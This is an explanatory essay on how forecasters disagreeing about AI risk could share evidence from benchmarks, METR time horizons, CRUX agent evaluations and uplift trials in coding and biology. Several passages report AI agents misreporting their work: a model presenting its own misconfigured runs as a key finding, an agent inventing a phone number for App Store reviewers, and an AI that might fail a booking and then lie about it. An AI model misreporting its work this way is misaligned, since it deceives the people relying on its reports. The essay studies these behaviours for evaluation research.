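In July 2025, people from both camps met at a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The workshop led to the joint essay that Asterisk published that November. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* co-authors (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen) revised it until all of them could sign.

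They expected most existing benchmarks to "saturate" within a few years, meaning that AI would match or beat human experts on all their tasks. They thought a single system might do this by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought the same of ARC-AGI (including its third version), a series of puzzle tests that many people associate with general intelligence.

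Progress on at least one of these tests has been faster than that date implied. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. It also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, said that the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. According to the software vendor MindStudio, the foundation's team still cautioned against treating the result as proof of general intelligence.

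The joint essay describes a disagreement about what saturation would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think existing benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they don't measure well what people take them to measure. A system could outscore everyone at fixing software issues on a benchmark and still be unable to replace software engineers. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that the gap between scores and usefulness is important, but they think it is smaller. They regard some benchmarks, including two of the collections that METR uses, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

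Both sides thought the benchmark was likely to saturate but disagreed about what that would mean, so saturation can't show which side is right. A shared indicator needs a result that the two sides interpret the same way but predict differently.

A stall in the scores would have been more informative, but mostly as a test of the worriers' view. The forecast in *AI 2027* depends on capabilities rising fast, so several years of flat results would have counted heavily against it. Narayanan and Kapoor would have had little reason to change their view whether scores rose or stalled.

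### The mathematics results of 2026

The joint essay also made a forecast that might embarrass both camps. It predicted that in early 2029 the world would probably still look basically as it did in 2025, with humans doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. The *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely", since its median dates for AI that could do virtually everything people do ranged from 2030 to 2035.

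In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

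If these results count as independent discoveries in science, the shared expectation failed more than two years early. But "independently" and "science" were left undefined. The results may not count as independent if people chose the problem, guided the search or checked the answer, and a mathematical proof may not count as science because it needs no experiment. A forecasting question with written resolution criteria would have had to address both points in advance.

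Both camps can fit the results into views they already held. A skeptic can point out that mathematics suits current training methods unusually well. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on problems and a program rewards correct answers. This works best in fields like mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the answer. It is harder to apply to a choice between research directions, which may take years to prove right or wrong. A worrier can answer that much of AI research is also coding, and often produces a number that shows whether an idea worked.

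Rosenberg and colleagues had already found signs of this outcome, since neither camp learned much about risk from their question about new mathematics. The camps still disagreed in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward mainly for a reason other than the mathematical results, and Kapoor and colleagues still expected society to adapt slowly. The results are remarkable as mathematics, but they changed the dispute over consequences very little.

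### Why a high score may not carry over to real work

METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as a sign that AI can do any job for a day. The people it timed had no background in the project, so they resembled new hires more than experienced staff. Its tasks cover only a few fields and are cleaner than most work, which involves other people and goals that a program cannot score. When METR judged AI's work as a whole instead of using automatic checks, performance dropped substantially.

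Epoch AI, a research group, has compared the two kinds of measure directly. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November 2026 test in which six models did tasks from Epoch's own work, and staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Fable.

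There had been no such gap a month earlier, in October, when *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave the leading models of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the same average of 65%. Those models were also close on the index, at 164 and 166, according to *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee). Models with nearly equal index scores therefore performed equally in October but very unequally a month later. The single score also doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra, which led overall, trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

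A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the grading criteria, so a manager would still have rejected it or sent it back. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues also note that developers sometimes train models for a benchmark, much as a teacher might drill students for the SAT.

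The tasks come from one small research organization, so the 17-point gap might not appear elsewhere. The results still support the skeptics' claim that people can't infer usefulness from an index. But Epoch had to drop a simple chart-making task from the October evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks as models reach the full standard. If they are right, a score could climb from 65% to 95% with little economic effect, and the last few points could matter more than all the earlier ones.

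Average scores also don't show how reliable a system is. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who cannot tell in advance which tasks will fail has to check all of them. Errors also accumulate over long jobs. A system that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will finish the whole job without an error only about 36% of the time.

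Both camps took this problem seriously in the joint essay. None of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029, even if it scored well on a benchmark version of the task. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient flight but will not send the customer to London by accident, whereas an AI system might fail to book anything and then lie about it. Ethan Mollick, a management professor who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, thinks such lapses are no longer the main problem. He writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are not mainly simple errors or hallucinations.

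METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed very similar trends. On that view, unreliability only delays the effects. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online critique, argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR doesn't account for how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. But it also estimates that horizons double every 4.3 months. At that rate, a tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months.

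The writer Ramez Naam sees a larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares horizons that people have extrapolated from Epoch's index with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 4.3 months, the companies' horizons would still be less than two years behind the extrapolated ones. Naam says they don't, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Whether real-world performance grows as fast as benchmark performance therefore matters more than how far behind it is today.

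Even a reliable system has little effect until people use it. The joint essay states a shared expectation that industries will hand over tasks gradually, as they come to trust AI and build what they need to work with it, at least until AI can match top humans at nearly everything. This limit may apply even after AI has automated its own research. At the CSET workshop, some participants found it obvious that such a system would succeed in many other fields. Others thought it would first need costly data from each field, or would have to learn by trial and error at the speed of real experiments. A score on a test of AI research does not show which view is right.

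### Assumptions that absorb contrary results

A view about the future of AI predicts a particular score only when combined with assumptions about what the test measures. When the prediction fails, people can keep the view and give up one of the assumptions.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern at the CSET workshop. Participants with strong opinions about AI research tended to expect either rapid progress toward very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off earlier. Each group's assumptions would let it explain contrary evidence as a temporary departure from the trend it expected. The paper concludes that new data may not settle in advance which group is right.

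Some AI models have struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress takes this failure at a simple task as evidence that the models lack general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress blames the software that connects the models to the computer, and predicts that scores will jump once developers improve it.

People can explain away good results too. If AI automates a growing share of research tasks, someone who expects fast progress will think this speeds up the automation of the rest. Someone who expects slow progress will reply that AI has taken over the tasks that were unusually easy to describe and grade, so rapid progress on those only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

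Because of such assumptions, two people can both reason correctly from the same result and yet learn very different amounts from it. Suppose that if the mouse-and-keyboard test measures general intelligence, a poor result has an 80% chance on the slow view and a 16% chance on the fast view. If it measures only the quality of the software, the chance is 80% on both views. For someone who is 90% sure that the test measures intelligence, a poor result is about 3.6 times as likely on the slow view as on the fast one. For someone who is 90% sure that it measures the software, a poor result is only about 1.09 times as likely.

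Both sides can still interpret later scores to fit their views. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The improvement fits the prediction that models would catch up once the tools were better. A skeptic can still point to the tasks that Astra failed, or argue that using a mouse was never the real obstacle.

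Time horizons depend on similar choices. METR uses a fixed success rate of 50% or 80%, although people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest tasks on which AI is more reliable than the people METR tested. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% measure over the same period. AI would then reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. Both calculations use METR's data, so the difference comes entirely from how the analyst defines human-level performance.

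Both camps can cite METR's November update. METR found continued exponential growth on some tasks but weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. When it asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. A worrier can take the same results to show which skills AI will learn next.

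Both sides offer these explanations honestly, and sometimes they are right. Bad software can hold back a good model, for example. But people often choose the explanation after they have seen the score, when they risk nothing by choosing it. The CRUX project tries to prevent this by recording predictions before it runs real-world tests.

### What worriers still learn from scores

Worriers accept many of these objections but still want the scores to help answer the narrower question of how soon AI could automate AI research. METR's tasks resemble part of that work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

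Scores can also give earlier warning than changes inside companies, because, as Toner and colleagues point out, a model must have an ability before anyone can adopt it. Counts of accidents or job losses come later still. Someone who takes scores seriously can correct a forecast quickly, as Cotra did. In January 2026, her median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. But the benchmark doesn't measure how much damage a system with a given time horizon would do.

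For now, METR mainly uses test results to judge what a model probably cannot do. The results are better evidence of inability than of ability, since a model that fails at tidy, well-specified research tasks is unlikely to manage untidy ones. In June, METR thought Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

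That kind of reassurance depends on having tasks that the models fail. As those tasks run out, METR has to rely more on what developers tell it. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, while METR ran only a few tests itself. Toner and colleagues warn that tests of the most sophisticated research work may not show much progress until shortly before full automation, so the scores could give the least warning of the change that worriers fear most. Even with better access, the evidence can be hard to interpret. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined confidential evidence at Anthropic and found that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

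## Real-world tests with predictions recorded beforehand

One remedy for people explaining away test results is to have them write down their predictions beforehand. CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) has tried this with tasks much closer to real work than a benchmark. A core team at Princeton, including Kapoor and Narayanan, leads the project, and its other members come from government, academia, civil society and industry.

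CRUX studies AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and work for long periods without supervision. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) defines its method, open-world evaluation, by five loose criteria. The agent works in a real setting on a task that would take a person days or weeks. The evaluators run only one or a few such tasks, may help the agent when it gets stuck, and judge it mainly by reading the logs of what it did.

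People may help the agent because a benchmark can underrate one that fails for a trivial reason, such as a website asking it to prove that it is human. In an open-world evaluation, a person can complete that check and record the help. The aim is to learn what agents can do under favorable conditions, since those abilities may soon be cheap and common. Several teams had already run tests like this. Nicholas Carlini, for example, spent about $20,000 having Claude write a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. Narayanan told Princeton University that so many teams starting at about the same time showed "pent-up demand for new approaches".

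### An agent publishes an iPhone app

For its first study, CRUX asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The team cared less about the code than about the publishing requirements, which included security certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance forms and a review by Apple. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program that lets a model operate a computer. The team told the agent that this was a test and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it.

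In 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy, filled out the forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. Building and submitting it cost about $25, but the whole run cost about $1,000 because the agent kept checking whether Apple had finished the review. Partway through, the agent found, unprompted, a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

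Kapoor and colleagues count two errors by the agent. It could not find login details that it already had, and a team member had to suggest reusing them. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, but Apple approved the app. People stepped in four other times, but the team attributed these to Apple's rules or its own setup. One intervention followed a crash of OpenClaw, and another was to approve a login, which Apple does not let software do. The finished app worked, apart from a sound switch that did nothing.

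The team concluded that spammers might soon submit thousands of apps this way, and it warned Apple four weeks before publishing. A thousand submissions would cost about $25,000. Whether the spam arrives also depends on Apple's defenses and whether it is profitable, so the test gives early warning of a possible harm but doesn't measure it. There was already some evidence that coding agents were slowing Apple's reviews, although the number of new apps was still well below its 2016 peak.

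Kapoor and colleagues report no forecasts for the app, so readers cannot tell whether the result should have surprised anyone. For the next study, CRUX ran a survey first.

### Two research questions for an AI agent

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) examines a question much closer to the dispute over risk, since *AI 2027* depends on AI systems taking over AI research. Most tests of that ability use tasks that a program can score. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but reviews are inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those accepted.

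The CRUX team's alternative is a "shadow evaluation", in which they give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then grade the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent cannot look the answer up, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. In one, the UK AI Security Institute examined whether developers could break a language model's personality down into traits and control each by changing the model's weights. In the other, a University of Toronto group sought an alarm that would go off when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, became less accurate on new data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had web access, computing power for experiments, and $3,000 to spend on the model. The team gave each agent five days, then extended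 the limit to six. The team also patched a bug in OpenClaw and asked both agents to rewrite their papers to make them more readable.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. The TabPFN agent had tried a few methods of detecting the problem, found that none worked well, and concluded that no method of that kind could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". David Africa found the personality paper's experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

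Both graders were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents also did nearly all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of hours of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing.

Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs to find out what happened in between and identified five kinds of failure. The agents had poor judgment about what makes research publishable, so they tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and treated weak negative results as findings. They responded uncreatively to criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. They also failed to start over when an approach wasn't working. The TabPFN agent gave up on six approaches within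 14 hours and then kept to its negative conclusion, although it had about 110 hours left.

The agents' other two, more mundane failures were managing their resources badly and losing track of their instructions. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

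To check whether OpenClaw or Opus had caused the problems, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It found a real dataset in which conditions had changed, whereas the Opus agents had relied mostly on artificial changes. But its experiments were also too small to support firm conclusions, and it contributed nothing new.

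### What the collaborators had predicted

Before the main runs, twelve of the project's collaborators filled out a survey. They knew how the team had set up the agent but not which questions it would get.

| Possible result | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The original authors give the paper at least a weak accept | 30% (median) | They rejected both papers |
| The agent answers the question defensibly or impresses the reviewer, but the paper falls short | 60% (median) | Open to dispute |
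| The agent takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| The agent gets stuck in a loop of errors it cannot fix | 9 of 11 said yes | No |
| The agent reports its results selectively | 7 of 11 said yes | The team found no sign of it |
| The paper has obvious formatting errors | 7 of 11 said yes | Yes |
| The agent takes a catastrophic action | 2 of 11 said yes | No |

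The most useful survey entry may be the one about the loop of errors, because it shows that most of these specialists expected the engineering to fail too. Without that record, a skeptic could easily have said after the results that everyone knew agents could do the engineering and that only the research was in doubt. The specialists' predictions about the research itself were more accurate. Seven of the twelve said that if the agent fell short of an acceptance, the main cause would be a lack of creativity or judgment, and the graders' comments largely support this.

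Other entries show that a recorded prediction can still be open to dispute. The 60% forecast covered two outcomes, answering the question and impressing the reviewer. The agents did not answer their questions, but their literature reviews impressed both graders and a few minor findings interested them, so the forecast could be judged right or wrong. It is also debatable whether the agents reported selectively. The team found that they dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted those claims, which is the opposite of cheating. Yet Africa wrote that the personality paper's results seemed to come from choices made after the fact, and some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was a way of gaming the task. The survey would have needed written resolution criteria to settle either point.

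Even a clear result barely distinguishes between most of the forecasters. One respondent gave the agent a 95% chance of an acceptance, and two gave it 10% or less. Treated as a single event, the rejections were at least 18 times as likely under the two low forecasts as under the high one (at least 90% against 5%). But nine of the twelve respondents gave answers between 20% and 60%. The rejections were only 1.4 times as likely under a forecast of 30% as under one of 50% (70% against 50%).

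The survey asked what the agents would do, but not how an acceptance or a rejection would change anyone's view of self-improving AI or of catastrophe. That second question matters most for the dispute over risk. Without answers to it, nobody can calculate how informative the result was for each camp, as Rosenberg and colleagues did for their questions. Kirgis and colleagues also report the answers without sorting them by respondents' views on AI risk, so readers cannot tell which camp predicted better.

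### How much weight two rejections can bear

The study consists of five runs on two papers, including two trial runs that the graders never saw. Five runs are enough to show that these agents can fail in this way, but far too few to estimate how often they do.

The grading was not blind, since the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also already answered the same questions in their own way. In a side comment, the personality reviewer wrote that the agent "basically misses the point of our paper", which a conference reviewer would have had no reason to care about. Roles also overlapped, as Africa and his coauthor Konstantinos Voudouris both took the prediction survey and reviewed the personality paper, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of the Princeton core team, had co-written the TabPFN paper. *Into the Unknown* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of AI research agents,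 notes that the CRUX graders judged the papers only after they were written. These problems would matter much more for a borderline paper, but they don't make the rejections doubtful, since the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either.

Kirgis and colleagues disclose most of these problems and their own leanings. Some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon, and the team says this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or got stuck on an early idea. The team published the reviews, survey answers and logs so that others can judge, but withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the question that was still unpublished.

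A worrier can accept every grade and still say that the team chose the wrong task. AI companies may be able to speed up their research a great deal by automating work that a program can score, without an agent ever writing a good conference paper. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, doubt that this would lead to explosive progress. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how slow steps limit the speed of a whole process. If AI makes a share a of the work s times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

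1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

Suppose AI does its share of AI research a hundred times faster. If that share is half of the work, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If it is 99%, research goes about 50 times as fast. The argument depends on how much of AI research is open-ended, which the shadow evaluation did not measure. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it remains to be seen whether open-ended research is on the critical path to self-improving AI.

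Negative results also go out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) argues that a failure is only "evidence about that model on that date", whereas a success stays informative because later models build on it. By that reasoning, the app result will stay informative, but the research result may not. This is a problem for a shared indicator, which would lose the failures that reassure skeptics but keep the successes that alarm worriers. Opus 4.8 was also not the strongest model available at the time. The team could not properly test Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

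Newer evidence is mixed. Gusev and Bernal Neira told groups of agents to make progress in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Within weeks, the agents had produced more than the two researchers could review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they were not holding the work to the standard of a top conference. *Into the Unknown* was harsher. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers, and none of the 135 submissions passed all three stages of grading. Only 21 passed the stage on research integrity, which includes checking that reported numbers match the recorded results. A submission failed a whole stage if it missed a single criterion, and the judge was an AI model.

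Repeating the same kind of test on each new generation of models would make the failures more informative. Kirgis and colleagues plan to do so with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no follow-up appears to have come out by early December 2026. A repeat also needs new questions, because the UK group has since published its personality paper and an agent with web access could now find the answer. But changing the questions each time will make it hard to tell whether the agents have improved or the questions have become easier.

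Despite the project's name, nobody prominent in either camp seems to have said publicly that a CRUX result changed their expectations. Kokotajlo and Cotra took part in conversations that informed the project, but Kokotajlo made his new forecast in November mainly for another reason. Kapoor and Narayanan present the rejections as tentative evidence of one more bottleneck, which fits what they already believed. They would like future core teams to include "adversarial collaborators", who could help choose the research questions and say in advance what an acceptance would mean to them.

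## Randomized trials of what people can do with AI

CRUX's tests show what an agent did on a task, while uplift trials measure how much difference AI makes to the people who use it. Researchers decide at random who may use AI, or on which tasks, then compare performance with and without it. The difference is the uplift.

Randomized trials answer objections from both camps. Outside a trial, people who use AI may be more skilled or may save it for tasks that suit it. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, so if the trial is large enough, AI is the most likely cause of a clear gap between the groups. The outcome is also something a person achieved, so a skeptic cannot dismiss it as just another benchmark score. A worrier can learn whether AI gives people abilities they would otherwise lack. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan recommended uplift studies as a middle way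 between "pure benchmarks or pure vibes", and Cotra wanted to see the trials that AI companies run on their own staff.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

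Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, with equal odds. It had developers define the tasks first because earlier studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise those counts just by making code wordier. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

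METR measured the change in working time as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. A negative S means that AI saved time. The result was +19%, so a task that would have taken two hours took about two hours and 23 minutes.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

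Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. Neither of these two would apply to someone starting a small program from scratch, and the researchers warn against generalizing. A skeptic can still cite the trial as a case where AI tools with impressive benchmark scores did not help in practice, and a worrier can reply that the tools soon improved. Both sides would find it harder to dismiss the finding that people who had used AI for many hours misjudged its effect by nearly 40 percentage points.

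### The disappearing control group

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

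AI seems to have gone from slowing the returning developers down to speeding them up, although both later intervals include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers these data very weak evidence of how much.

The trouble was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

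A trial can miss a large time saving if a developer withholds even one task. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Other developers ran several AI agents at once while doing something else, so they could not say how long any one task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

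This kind of trial therefore becomes a worse indicator of AI's usefulness as AI becomes more useful. METR is considering higher pay, shorter experiments and tasks that the researchers choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but those who depend on AI would have even more reason to decline to take part. The trials may also cost more, because METR has to pay for the hours that people spend working more slowly without AI.

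Surveys are cheaper than trials, but they rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which the trials were meant to avoid. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording, while the median for speed was 3 times. METR expects speed to exceed value because people use AI for things that would not otherwise have been worth doing. Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial asked different people different questions, so both results could be right. However, METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

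METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of work that seven of its technical staff did with a coding agent in January. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the true benefit. There was no control group, so a skeptic has good reason to doubt these estimates. The same is true of what AI companies report about their own productivity.

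### Novices in a biology laboratory

Coding trials provide evidence about how fast AI might improve. For misuse, a more direct question is whether AI can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. By early 2025, language models were outscoring most virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, but nobody knew how much the models would help a novice in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. Participants worked alone on a series of tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet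 plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares those predictions with the results.

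| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated the novices and greatly overestimated AI. But the trial is less conclusive than the last row suggests. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to about 17%. So the data are compatible with AI seriously hindering novices or more than doubling their chances of success.

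The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, reaching 21 of 22 intermediate steps more often than the other group. These results look like a modest benefit, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

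### Two readings of the same null result

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, describe how people disagreed about what the trial showed. Some thought it confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, know-how acquired only through practice. If they are right, better chatbots may not help novices much. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough, in which case the reassuring result could stop holding with the next release.

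Researchers could check this dispute against records, unlike many disputes over benchmark scores. Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the original coding of one task, 56 people with AI had started the hands-on work with a suitable plan and only 12 had succeeded, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The success rate among those who started with a workable plan was therefore about 41%, not 21%.

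The models had often given wrong advice at the planning stage. Newer models from 2026 no longer made several of these important mistakes, and they handled badly worded questions better. This partly supports the second reading. It does not show that a 2026 model would have raised the final success rate, since some people with bad plans might have failed later anyway.

A week earlier, SecureBio had argued against relying on inexperience for protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives that view some support too, because novices in both groups did far better than expected at one task that experts had thought would depend on tacit knowledge.

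Results were very different for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology questions and coding problems, with or without AI. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, well above the value of 1 that would mean no effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The two trials used different tasks, so comparing them cannot show how much of the gap comes from the laboratory itself.

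No large laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have reported results by early December. The AI company Reflection ran a trial before releasing its model Beam in November, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It tested whether Beam would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, would. The trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small and that one participant's result was far from the rest. Those limitations make the result uncertain, so it does not support a finding of no uplift. The company has only begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

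### How far a trial is from an attack

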